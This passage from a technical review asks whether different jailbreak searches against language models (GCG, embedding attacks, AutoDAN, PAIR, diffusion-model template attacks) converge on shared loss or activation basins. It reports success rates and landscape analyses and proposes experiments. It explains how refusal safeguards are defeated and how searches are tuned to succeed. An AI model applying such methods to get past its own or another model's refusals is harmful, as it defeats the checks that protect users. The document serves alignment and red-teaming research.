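A continuous search has a local minimum at the input vectors e if, for some distance r,

L(e) ≤ L(e + δ) for every change δ shorter than r

These definitions can give very different answers for the same loss. Suppose a prompt has two free positions and the vocabulary has four tokens, whose embeddings are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. Let the loss for tokens a and b be

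L(a, b) = 4(a − b)² + ((a + b)/2 − 3)²

The first term penalizes a mismatch between the tokens, and the second penalizes a low average. At (0, 0) the loss is 9. Changing either token to 1 raises it to 10.25, and changing it to 2 or 3 raises it further, so a swap search gets stuck there. It would also get stuck at (1, 1), where the loss is 4, and at (2, 2), where it is 1. Including the best solution, (3, 3), a swap search has four local minima. A continuous search has only one, because it can raise both numbers together and move from (0, 0) to (3, 3) without the loss ever rising.

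Solutions in separate basins of the continuous loss can also be one step apart in a discrete search. If a prompt has a single free position, for example, any token can be swapped for any other in one step. A search that tries every token will find the best one even if high-loss regions separate the embeddings, while a continuous search may stop at the first local minimum it reaches.

Real swap searches check only some of a string's neighbours. A string of 20 tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary has 639,980 neighbours, and GCG typically runs the model on a few hundred per step, using gradients to choose them. In *Functional Homotopy*, Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) tested how well gradients do this by trying every token in the vocabulary at a given position, ranking the tokens by actual loss, and comparing that ranking with the gradient's. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the gradient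 scored between 0.503 and 0.517 in four models, while a random order scored about 0.50. The same comparison typically gives more than 0.90 for image models.

The measure may be too coarse to show what GCG gains from gradients. If it weights every depth in the list about equally, a random order would score 0.5, and a gradient that perfectly identified the best 256 of 32,000 tokens but ordered the rest at random would score only about 0.53. In actual attacks on Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 63.5% of requests after 1,000 steps, compared with 37.5% for random swaps. The advantage was smaller on Llama 3 (59.0% against 47.0%), and it disappears if we allow for GCG's steps taking 85% longer.

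A GCG run may stop at a string that some untried token swap would improve, so two runs that end at different strings haven't necessarily found different minima.

### Barriers and the paths around them

Two neural networks trained from different random starting weights usually end with very different weights, yet researchers can often find a simple curve between them along which the loss stays low. This property, called mode connectivity, means that solutions that seem separate can lie in one connected region of low loss.

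The same idea applies to inputs. For a path γ(t) that runs from solution A at t = 0 to solution C at t = 1, the loss barrier is

B(γ) = max L(γ(t)) − max(L(A), L(C))

where the first maximum is over all points on the path. The barrier that really separates the solutions is the lowest value of B over every possible path. A high barrier on a straight line is therefore weak evidence of separation, because there may be a way around it, whereas one low path is enough to show that the solutions are connected.

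Whether a barrier exists also depends on which loss is measured. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) found a path in weight space between an ordinary image classifier and one trained to resist attacks. The loss on ordinary images had no barrier along this path, but the loss on attacked images did.

In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) looked for low-loss paths between inputs to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They took two images that the model confidently assigned to the same class, blended one into the other in 1,000 steps, and found the blend with the highest loss. They then adjusted that blend to lower its loss, allowing only changes perpendicular to the line between the two images so that it couldn't move back toward either one. Straight lines from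 the adjusted blend to the original images formed a new path. If the loss still rose by more than 0.001 along part of that path, they repeated the procedure there.

The detour was usually tiny, and the adjusted blend looked almost the same as before. Vrabel and colleagues found a low-loss path for every pair they tried, including pairs of a real image and an adversarial one (a picture of something else that they had altered slightly to make the model misclassify it). The paths to adversarial images needed more rounds of adjustment.

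To see whether this difference was general, they measured 5,000 pairs of each kind along straight lines, before making any detours:

| Pair | Mean peak loss | Median peak loss | Mean barrier | Median barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two real images | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Real and adversarial image | 5.82 | 5.99 | 5.19 | 5.30 |

A loss of 2.27 means the model gives the shared class a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 5.82 means about 0.3%. The barriers are a fairer comparison than the peaks, because many of the real images had a substantial loss to begin with.

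The gap is large, but the attack may not account for all of it. Two real images from one class show the same kind of object, whereas a real image and an adversarial one show different objects. Blending a golf ball with a revolver might confuse the model even without an attack. Comparisons between jailbreaks have the same problem, since a string of nonsense and a readable story differ in much more than the search that produced them.

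### Why high dimensions favour connection

Low-loss paths also appeared in an untrained network with random weights. Vrabel and colleagues therefore suspect that connectivity comes mostly from geometry, and they explain it with percolation theory, which studies when a liquid can pass through a porous material.

If the input space is divided into tiny cubes, each labelled with the network's output there, two inputs with the same output are connected when a chain of neighbouring cubes with that label runs between them. A cube in d dimensions has 2d neighbours across its faces. If each neighbour has a 1% chance of having the same label, a cube in two dimensions has on average 0.04 matching neighbours, so most chains end immediately. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 dimensions, so each cube has on average about 3,000 matching neighbours, and a chain can almost always continue.

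They conjecture that the chance of two such inputs being unconnected shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their argument covers only networks with random weights, and they assume that the labels of neighbouring cubes are independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs, which should make connections more likely. For trained networks, the evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers.

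The conjecture might still be a reasonable starting guess for continuous attacks on language models, since 20 added vectors in Llama 2 contain 81,920 adjustable numbers. Text attacks could behave similarly. If one in 640,000 of all 20-token strings worked, and the working strings were scattered at random, each would have on average one working neighbour differing by one token. Large connected networks of solutions start to form at roughly that density. Working strings are surely not scattered at random, so this calculation only shows that jailbreaks can be very rare and still be connected.

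### What "same basin" can still mean

If most inputs with the same output are connected, then finding a low-loss path between two jailbreaks tells us little about the searches that found them. A ring-shaped valley shows why. The loss

L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)²

is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The straight line between the solutions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) crosses the centre, where the loss is 1, but the path around the circle has no barrier. Yet a downhill search ends at whichever point of the circle is nearest to its start. Searches that begin on opposite sides end on opposite sides, and a solution that someone pushes along the circle doesn't come back.

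The first section described a shared basin as having both no barrier between solutions and a pull toward a common place. The ring in this example has no barrier between its solutions, but the pull is only toward the ring as a whole. Activations could also differ greatly from one side of the ring to the other.

It is still informative to test whether a specified search rule reaches the same solutions from different starting points, and to measure how much the activations change along the path between solutions. Barrier heights are also useful to compare. If the barrier between two solutions from different searches is higher than the barrier between two solutions from one search, the searches have probably found different parts of the landscape, even if a long path around the barrier connects them.

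### Paths between jailbreak images

The most direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from models that accept images as well as text. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, adjusted the pixels of a harmless picture until Qwen3-VL-8B answered a harmful question that accompanied it. They ran this continuous search from random starts to get two jailbreak images, x₁ and x₂, and then joined them with a curve:

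x(u) = (1 − u)² x₁ + 2u(1 − u) x_c + u² x₂, for u from 0 to 1

The control image x_c determines how the curve bends, and they adjusted it to lower the average loss along the curve. The loss rose to 5.26 near the middle of the straight line between the two images, but never exceeded about 0.0001 on the fitted curve. When they tested 21 evenly spaced images from each path, all 21 on the curve jailbroke the model, compared with 12 on the straight line, where the failures were mostly in the middle.

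A ring-shaped valley would produce this result, but so would other shapes. At the midpoint of the curve, the formula gives x₁/4 + x_c/2 + x₂/4, so the control image contributes half of the picture. Fitting the control image is another jailbreak search with as many free parameters as the original one. The experiment shows that there are many jailbreaks between the endpoints, but not that searches tend toward any particular one. The published comparison covers only one pair of images, and both came from the same search and had to stay close to the same picture.

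The shape of the loss landscape also depends on the objective. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, compared the usual loss, which targets exact words, with one that rewards any words of similar meaning. They plotted each loss along two random directions in image space. The usual loss fluctuated sharply and had scattered minima, while the meaning-based loss was smoother and its minima were close together. With the meaning-based loss, the attack's success rate on the model used for the search rose from 72.4% to 81.6% on one benchmark and from 57.7% to 72.7% on another.

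We can't count the basins from these plots, because a straight cut through the ring-shaped valley shows two separate dips even though the valley is connected. The meaning-based loss may also look smoother partly because it cannot exceed 2, while the usual loss has no upper limit. But the results suggest that requiring exact words makes the landscape more rugged. If so, two searches might end in different places mainly because of the target their designers chose.

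### How much the starting point matters for text

Wang and colleagues' method, Functional Homotopy, changes the loss landscape during the search. They first fine-tuned a safe model until it became compliant, saving copies along the way. They then attacked one of the most compliant copies, used the solution as the starting point for attacking a slightly safer copy, and repeated this until they reached the original model. At each stage the search made only random token swaps. The table gives success rates on 200 requests after 1,000 steps, as scored by a judge model.

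| Search | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random swaps, usual start | 37.5% | 47.0% |
| Random swaps, by way of weakened copies | 99.5% | 76.5% |
| GCG, usual start | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| AutoDAN | 61.5% | 19.5% |

On Llama 2, random swaps could therefore solve almost every request from a good starting point, but they failed on most requests from the usual start. This is evidence against a single basin that swap searches reach wherever they begin. Some of the failed searches may only have needed more steps, though, because the success rate from the usual start was still rising between 500 and 1,000 steps. The route through the weakened copies isn't a low-loss path in the original model, since each copy has a different loss landscape.

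*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that a simple hill-climbing search for harmless prompts on Llama 3 8B also runs into local optima, and recommends searching more broadly. *SAGE* (2026) measured how far apart two prompts can be before their accuracies become unrelated, and found that this distance was nearly four times as long for one task as for two others. If harmful requests vary as much, some may have one broad basin and others many small ones, and an average over requests would hide the difference.

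### When the lowest loss is not the best jailbreak

A loss basin is defined by the attack loss, which only approximates what an attacker wants. *Breadth Beats Depth* compares two ways of choosing a final suffix from those GCG produced on Llama 2 for a set of training requests. Choosing the suffix with the lowest average loss gave a success rate of 55.0% on the test requests. A rule that also considered the loss on the hardest requests and the number of requests with a low loss gave 78.7%.

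All of these measures come from the same loss, so averaging is part of the problem. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 4.0 on three requests, and another has a loss of 1.5 on each. The first has the lower average, 1.4, but if a request succeeds whenever its loss is below 2, the first suffix works on two requests and the second on all three. Overfitting could also contribute, because GCG trained the suffixes on only 20 requests.

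The mismatch also appears over the course of a search. Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, tracked GCG and one of its variants on Llama 3 8B for 500 steps. The loss kept falling to the end, but the success rate had largely levelled off by about step 350. Xiao is also an author of *Breadth Beats Depth*, so the two papers' results aren't independent.

Wang and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they fine-tuned models to produce the agreeable opening. Some models learned to give only the opening, which a judge would rightly count as a failure. The regions of low loss and successful jailbreaks therefore overlap only partly. Two searches could share a loss basin even if only one had found a jailbreak, and a path with no loss barrier could still pass through prompts that don't work. For this reason, it was useful that *Jailbreak Connectivity* reported successes as well as losses along its paths.

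### Maps of harmful behaviour

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) maps how harmful a model's replies are on a grid of 625 cells, without using the attack loss. One axis measures how indirect a prompt is, from a plain request to a metaphor, and the other measures how much authority the speaker appears to have. A language model assigns each prompt to a cell, judge models score the reply for harm from 0 to 1, and the cell keeps its highest-scoring prompt. A search called MAP-Elites fills the grid by altering prompts it has already stored.

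Munshi and colleagues gave this search and four others 15,000 queries each. Coverage is the share of cells a search filled, and high-harm cells are those with a score above 0.5.

| Search | Coverage, Llama 3 8B | High-harm cells | Coverage, GPT-OSS-20B | High-harm cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.28% | 30 | 0.80% | 3 |
| GCG | 7.20% | 173 | 34.72% | 0 |
| TAP | 41.76% | 255 | 25.60% | 68 |
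| PAIR | 61.44% | 291 | 63.20% | 73 |
| MAP-Elites | 63.04% | 370 | 36.32% | 146 |

The GCG figures for Llama 3 cannot both be right, because 7.20% of the grid is only 45 cells. On GPT-5 Mini, MAP-Elites filled 72.32% of the grid, and no search scored above 0.5.

Munshi and colleagues call adjacent high-harm cells "behavioral attraction basins", but they aren't basins in this article's sense. The map shows no movement, and no experiment disturbs a prompt to see whether a search brings it back. Neighbouring cells may hold prompts about different harmful topics. The cells aren't activation basins either, because the map contains no measurements from inside the model. Munshi and colleagues also derive a limit on defences that rewrite prompts, but the derivation assumes only that harm varies smoothly over prompts and doesn't require attraction.

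Keeping only the best prompt in each cell may also make the high-harm areas look more solid than they are. On Llama 3, 370 of the 394 filled cells were high-harm, and the budget averaged about 38 queries per filled cell. If only 5% of prompts in every cell produced a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in 38 attempts would be 1 − 0.95³⁸, or about 86%. An almost unbroken area of high harm could therefore appear even if the model refuses most prompts in every part of it.

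The maps show that successful prompts can differ widely in style, and that the choice of search affects which styles appear. This is evidence against convergence in the wording of jailbreaks, but it has little bearing on convergence in activations, because prompts in distant cells of the maps could shift the model's activations in the same direction.

### The test that is missing

None of this evidence compares a discrete solution with a continuous one for the same request. Researchers can make that comparison on an openly available model by running GCG and an embedding attack on the same request, with the same target opening and the same number of added positions. They can then measure the loss along the straight line from the embeddings of GCG's tokens to the embedding attack's solution, and fit a curve between the two to look for a path with lower loss.

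A low barrier on the fitted curve would be unsurprising, given how easily researchers have connected images. The more useful figure is how the barrier between methods compares with the barriers within each method:

excess = B(GCG, embedding) − ½ [B(GCG, GCG) + B(embedding, embedding)]

where each B is an average over many pairs of independent runs. An excess near zero would mean that solutions from different methods are no more separate than repeated solutions from one method. A large positive excess would suggest that the methods find different parts of the landscape. Every pair needs the same type of path and the same effort to fit it, or the difference might only reflect how hard the researchers looked.

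The embedding attack also needs a limit on the size of its vectors. Without one, its solutions may lie far from any token embedding, and the loss barrier would mostly reflect that distance. Judging the replies along each path would show whether the jailbreak still works there. Recording the activations would show whether connected inputs also have similar effects inside the model.

Running the same descent rule from both solutions, as the first section suggested, would also test for attraction. If each descent stops near where it began, the landscape is more like the ring, and the starting point determines which jailbreak a search finds.

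No published study appears to have tested whether separate jailbreak solutions share a loss basin. *Jailbreak Connectivity* comes closest, but both endpoints of its path are images from one continuous search. Vrabel and colleagues compared inputs of different origins, but they studied image classifiers, which don't refuse requests.

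## Attracting regions in the forward pass

Different searches could also produce similar activations because of the model rather than the search methods. If the model's layers pull nearby activations together, two jailbreaks could be some distance apart in a middle layer and close together in a late one.

A one-dimensional example shows how this could work. Suppose that every layer turns an activation x into

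f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³

Activations that start at 0.2 and 0.9 are 0.7 apart. After six layers they reach about 0.995 and 1.000, so the gap has almost closed. An activation that starts at −0.2 ends near −0.995. The attractors are 1 and −1, and the boundary between their basins is at 0. Each layer multiplies a small gap between two activations by the slope of f, which is 1.5 − 1.5x². The slope is 1.5 at the boundary, where the layer expands the gap, and almost 0 close to either attractor, where the layer compresses it.

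A real model has only a few dozen layers, and each is different, so an activation may never settle. Researchers therefore look for regions that the layers compress, separated by regions that they expand, which is a looser requirement than an attractor.

### Plateaus between prompts

Janiak and colleagues tested for such regions by blending two prompts. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), they recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for each prompt, giving A and B. They then gave the rest of the model, F, a mixture of the two and measured how far the final activation moved:

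d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))|, for α from 0 to 1

If the layers responded evenly, d would rise in a straight line. It roughly did for sentences that differed only in a word such as "mist" or "dust". When the last words called for different continuations, d stayed nearly flat, jumped partway along and flattened out again. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper with training. Models with random weights had almost straight lines, so the plateaus come from training.

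Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, which many of the jailbreak experiments used. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. Each additional layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary, although some pairs of prompts had no plateau. Freezing the outputs of the feedforward blocks, which process each token position separately, removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. A GCG suffix displaces the request's activation through attention, so the feedforward blocks might then pull it toward the nearest plateau. This is speculation, since GPT-2 has no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat.

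### The circular probe

The most detailed study of these regions is *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities. Finlayson and colleagues took an activation x and a direction u of length 1 at right angles to it, and drew a circle through x:

γ(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

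Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1. The vector on the circle is x at 0°, points along u at 90° and is −x at 180°. All vectors on the circle have the same length as x, so any difference in how the layers process them comes from direction alone.

They passed the whole circle through one or more layers, f, which turned it into another closed curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). The speed of this curve, |dη/dθ|, measures how much the output changes for a small turn at the input. The layers expand the space where the speed is high and compress it where the speed is low, and a basin is a range of angles where the speed dips.

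This compression is only relative to the rest of the circle. If the layers stretch distances by a factor of 2 near the activation and 6 elsewhere, the activation is in a basin by this measure, even though its neighbours move away from it. In the one-dimensional example, by contrast, activations near an attractor moved closer together.

In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, activations from ordinary text lay in dips in speed, with peaks roughly 90° away on either side. To test whether only these natural activations lie in dips, Finlayson and colleagues made synthetic ones with similar statistics. "Shuffled" activations combine coordinates from different natural activations, and "Gaussian" activations are random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. The synthetic activations also lay in dips, so the speed at a single activation wasn't enough to distinguish them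 from natural ones.

The difference appeared after the circle through two activations passed through several layers. Between two natural activations, the speed rose to a peak, called a velocity barrier. Two synthetic activations generally lay in a single dip with no barrier between them. The table shows how well barrier height distinguished 128 natural pairs from synthetic ones, measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair. Guessing would score 0.5.

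| Model | Natural against shuffled | Natural against Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.996 | 0.984 |

These scores show that natural pairs have higher barriers, but not that a disturbed activation returns to where it was. The evidence for a return comes from activation lengths. Layers usually lengthen natural activations slightly but shorten many synthetic ones. As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth gradually approached the natural rate, and Finlayson and colleagues infer that the model had moved them into more natural regions. This evidence is indirect, because two activations can grow at the same rate in different regions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), an earlier study, is broadly consistent with these results. It found that activations assembled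 from features that a second network had extracted from the model lacked the plateaus found around real ones.

The barriers are as much an argument against jailbreaks converging as for it. Finlayson and colleagues sampled natural activations from random positions in random documents, and the layers kept them apart. A meaningless suffix and a role-play story are also very different texts, so we might expect their activations to occupy separate basins unless something about compliance brings them together.

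The difference between natural and synthetic activations may also matter when comparing discrete and continuous searches. Because an embedding attack isn't limited to real tokens, its activations may behave more like the synthetic ones and have no barriers around them. The lack of a barrier between two embedding solutions would then be only weak evidence that they exploit the same weakness.

### Moving one token into the refusal basin

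Finlayson and colleagues also looked for basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They mapped the expansion around the activation at each token of the model's reply. One axis of each map was the refusal direction and the other was a random direction.

When the model explained why the sky is blue, each token's activation lay in a basin, and many of the maps showed a second, shallower basin further along the refusal direction. When the model refused to answer a question about poisoning someone, the activations lay in the basin on the refusal side, and many maps showed a shallow basin on the compliance side.

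They then repeated the harmless question and steered only the first token of the reply, moving its activation into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations at most of the following tokens also lay in the refusal basin. Steering for refusal usually adds a weaker vector at every position, but here a stronger vector at one position was enough.

The experiment shows that one activation can determine whether the reply becomes a refusal. It does not show how much the refusal basin contributes afterwards, because each new word is also conditioned on the words before it. Once a reply opens with a refusal, it is likely to continue as one, and the later activations would lie on the refusal side even if the layers had no tendency to pull them there.

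It also moved the model in the opposite direction from a jailbreak, and moving the model towards a jailbreak may be harder or easier. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) found a large asymmetry of this kind between correct and false answers. Intervening at a single step of generation turned correct answers into false ones in 58% to 67% of cases, whichever step was chosen. The reverse intervention worked in at most 29% of cases, against a baseline of about 10%.

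The refusal maps cover two requests in one model, and none of the prompts was a jailbreak. Each map is also a flat slice through a space with thousands of dimensions, so two basins that look separate could be connected outside the slice, like the two dips in a cut through a ring-shaped valley. Compliance may also have more than one basin. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) reports that a single concept can have several attractors and that attractors for different families of concepts form in different layers.

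The evidence that basins affect behaviour is better for languages. Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, and used them to steer Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. A fixed steering vector can stop short of the Chinese basin or overshoot it, so they adjusted the vector's strength for each token to reach the bottom of the basin. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese, on 10,000 tokens from each source.

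| Steering strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adjusted to reach the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

The basins predicted a useful strength without tuning, which would be surprising if they were an artefact of the maps. However, the method beat a tuned vector by only 1 to 3 percentage points, and on Wikipedia it was still 10 points short of the best possible result. Finlayson and colleagues report no such test for refusal.

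### Do layers correct or amplify differences?

Basins require later layers to undo some changes to the activation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows this directly in five of seven model families. Each layer adds a vector to the activation. The vectors from neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and as low as −0.4, so each layer partly cancelled what the previous one had added. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly.

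The cancellation was selective. If a layer responds to a small change Δ along some direction by adding λΔ, the change that remains is

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

For the strongest directions in the previous layer's contribution, λ clustered around −1, which removes the contribution, and around 0.5, which increases it by half.

Selective cancellation could make attacks converge in direction without any basin. For example, the shifts (4, 3) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0.28. If the next layer reinforces the first coordinate with λ = 0.5 and cancels the second with λ = −1, both shifts become (6, 0) and their cosine rises to 1. The real effect would be much weaker, because the directions in this analysis made up only about 15% of the variance in the previous layer's contribution. GPT-2 has plateaus but lacks this cancellation between neighbouring layers, so the two are distinct.

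Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim asked whether plateaus protect against some changes more than others. In six models, they turned an early activation toward a meaningful direction, such as the difference between male and female subjects, until the response near the output crossed a threshold. They then turned it toward a mixture of two such directions. If each direction alone crosses the threshold at the same size of turn, an even mixture has to go further by a factor of

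2^(1/2 − 1/p)

where p measures how much the model favours the pure directions. Random directions gave a p of about 2, so mixing them made no difference. Meaningful directions gave about 2.3, which means that a mixture needs a turn about 5% larger. The refusal direction is also a difference in means, so a jailbreak that shifts activations along it might leave a plateau slightly sooner than one that mixes it with something else.

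Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as error correction, with the layers suppressing noise and keeping meaningful signals. They acknowledge that the plateaus could instead reflect broad basins of attraction, or a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the surface where natural ones lie. Any of these would reduce the differences between attacks, but only a basin would make their activations converge on the same region.

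Some measurements are evidence against attracting regions. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that training makes the individual layers of Pythia models more sensitive to disturbances. But the directions that one layer stretches most also line up less well with those that the next layer stretches, so the complete forward pass stretches disturbances only moderately. The study tracked the most sensitive direction at each layer, so differences along most other directions could still shrink. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos, in which small differences grow, as models generate text. This is compatible with plateaus, because a small change that makes the model choose a different word can alter everything that follows.

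Where the correction happens in the network also matters. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that disturbed activations in Llama 3.1 8B corrected themselves most reliably in the lower layers. Ball and colleagues measured their jailbreak vectors in the middle layers, where different attacks still formed separate clusters. If jailbreaks behave like those disturbances, the earlier layers that correct most reliably had not brought the attacks together.

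### Models that revise the whole reply

In a diffusion language model, the word "basin" has a more literal meaning. The model starts with a reply that is all blanks and fills them in over many steps, re-estimating every remaining blank each time. The same process acts repeatedly on the same reply, so we can ask where a half-finished reply is heading and whether it recovers from interference.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, define an energy gap for each stage of the process:

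ΔE = log [p(final reply is safe) / p(final reply is harmful)]

A half-finished reply is in the safe basin if ΔE is positive and in the harmful basin if it is negative. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible replies, so Bach and colleagues estimate ΔE by comparing the probabilities of typical refusal words and typical compliance words at each blank. "Energy" here means log-odds, and the boundary between the basins is where the odds are even.

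They averaged the estimated gap over 400 harmful requests for each condition. Without an attack, the gap stayed positive and the model refused. Under template attacks, which place fixed text in the reply before generation begins, the gap started near zero and fell into the harmful basin. Anchoring attacks interfere later, overwriting the model's predictions with parts of a harmful reply. The gap partly recovered when this interference came at the first step, but not when it came several steps later. This comparison is close to the disturbance test for a basin, and it suggests that there is a pull toward safety that weakens once some of the words are fixed.

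Bach and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much the model's predictions must change for a reply to cross from +δ to −δ. In simplified form it is

K ≥ 4δ² / (T M G²)

where K measures the total speed of change in the predictions, T is the time the crossing takes, M is the largest number of blanks during it, and G limits how strongly the gap responds to such changes. Doubling the height of the barrier quadruples the minimum. But an attack that starts near zero has almost no barrier left to cross, so the limit demands little of the template attacks.

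Because the gap is a single number, ending in the harmful basin shows only that attacks crossed the same threshold. Even similar attacks can take different routes there. Bach and colleagues compared two template attacks on the Dream-7B model, PAD and DIJA, with harmless prompts. The rate of change in the refusal and compliance words distinguished PAD from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, but DIJA with only 0.76. A measure based on the whole vocabulary reached 0.92 on DIJA but was near chance on PAD, at 0.52.

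Bach and colleagues think their account applies only partly to ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. Researchers can still read an ordinary model's initial inclination, since the probabilities for the first token play a similar role. They cannot follow the descent into a basin, because that requires several successive estimates of the same word, and an ordinary model never returns to a word it has written. Bach and colleagues add that tracking an activation from layer to layer measures something different, so their limit does not apply there. Searches such as GCG would need redesigning to work on diffusion models, so these results concern a different set of attacks.

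### Linking basins to jailbreak endpoints

The circular probe and the collections of successful jailbreaks both exist, but no experiment has combined them. Researchers could run GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and an embedding attack on the same requests in one open model, keep the prompts that a reliable judge counts as successes, and record the middle-layer activations at the end of each prompt. They could then draw a circle through the endpoints of two searches for the same request and measure the barrier between those endpoints.

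The barrier is informative only when compared with others, such as the barrier between two successes of the same search and the barrier between a success and a failed attempt. Requests with harmless text of similar length added would show the effect of adding any text. Low barriers between the successes of different searches, together with high barriers between successes and failures, would point to a common compliance basin. If high barriers separated each search's successes from those of the others, the model would have several such basins. If there were no barrier even between successes and failures, the basins would have little to do with refusal.

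A second measurement would test whether the layers pull the endpoints together. For endpoints a and b, and later layers f, the change in their relative distance is

R = [2|f(a) − f(b)| / (|f(a)| + |f(b)|)] ÷ [2|a − b| / (|a| + |b|)]

Dividing by the lengths matters because activations grow from layer to layer. For example, suppose two endpoints have length 100 and are 50 apart at one layer, then have length 200 and are 60 apart at a later layer. Their relative distance has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, so R is 0.6. Ordinary prompts whose answers begin with the same words provide the baseline, since a shared opening alone makes late activations similar. Only a lower R for the jailbreaks than for these prompts would suggest an attraction specific to jailbreaks.

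The researchers would also have to disturb the endpoints, for instance by moving each one part of the way back toward the plain request. In a basin, later layers would shrink a small disturbance and the model would still comply, but a large enough disturbance would make it refuse. The whole prompt has to remain in place. Finlayson and colleagues removed the preceding text in some experiments to isolate the feedforward blocks, but doing so here would remove the jailbreak, because a GCG suffix acts through attention to that text.

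## Whether convergence extends across models

The experiments so far compared attacks within one model at a time. If the component that attacks share exists only in that model, a defender has to search again for each new model. But an attacker could exploit a component that other models also have, by developing a jailbreak on a model with public weights and using it against one with secret weights. A jailbreak transfers if it works on a model or request it was not optimized for.

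### Comparing activations from two models

We can't directly subtract one model's activation from another's. The vectors may have different numbers of coordinates (4,096 in Llama 3 8B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B), and even when the numbers match, the coordinates have no common meaning. Suppose one model refuses whenever its first coordinate exceeds 1, and a second model is a copy with the first two coordinates swapped and the later layers adjusted to match. Both models answer every prompt identically, but refusal falls along (−1, 0) in the first and (0, −1) in the second, and the cosine between those directions is 0.

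*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares small models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Their refusal directions were nearly orthogonal to one another, with cosines between −0.019 and 0.032.

Researchers therefore compare how each model arranges the same set of prompts. One method lists every prompt's k nearest neighbours in each model's activation space. If G is the set of all prompt-neighbour pairs in one model and G′ is the set in the other, their similarity is

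|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

Rotating or rescaling a space doesn't change which points are neighbours, so it doesn't affect this measure. If the models agree on a fraction q of the neighbours, the similarity is q/(2 − q), so agreement on half gives 0.33.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations among all the prompts at once. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one prompt per row and the average of each column subtracted. Then

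CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if one space is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. But CKA can also be high by chance. For unrelated activations that vary equally in all d directions, it is about d/(n + d) with n prompts, or 0.98 for 100 prompts and 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, but researchers still have to measure it.

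### Do models become more alike as they improve?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a common model of the world, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, a weakness in how one strong model represents prompts might also appear in others.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this after correcting the similarity scores for chance. They repeatedly shuffled the pairing of inputs between the two models and found the score τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded. They then replaced each real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s was below τ. They applied the same correction when reporting only the best-matching pair of layers, a common practice that favours deep models because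 they have more pairs to choose from.

Across 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between nearest-neighbour similarity and ability stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the inputs they placed near each other increasingly matched those in the vision models, but the distances between them did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, that only these local neighbourhoods converge.

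*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that studies disagree because they use different criteria for alignment, and that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria are met reliably from one run to the next.

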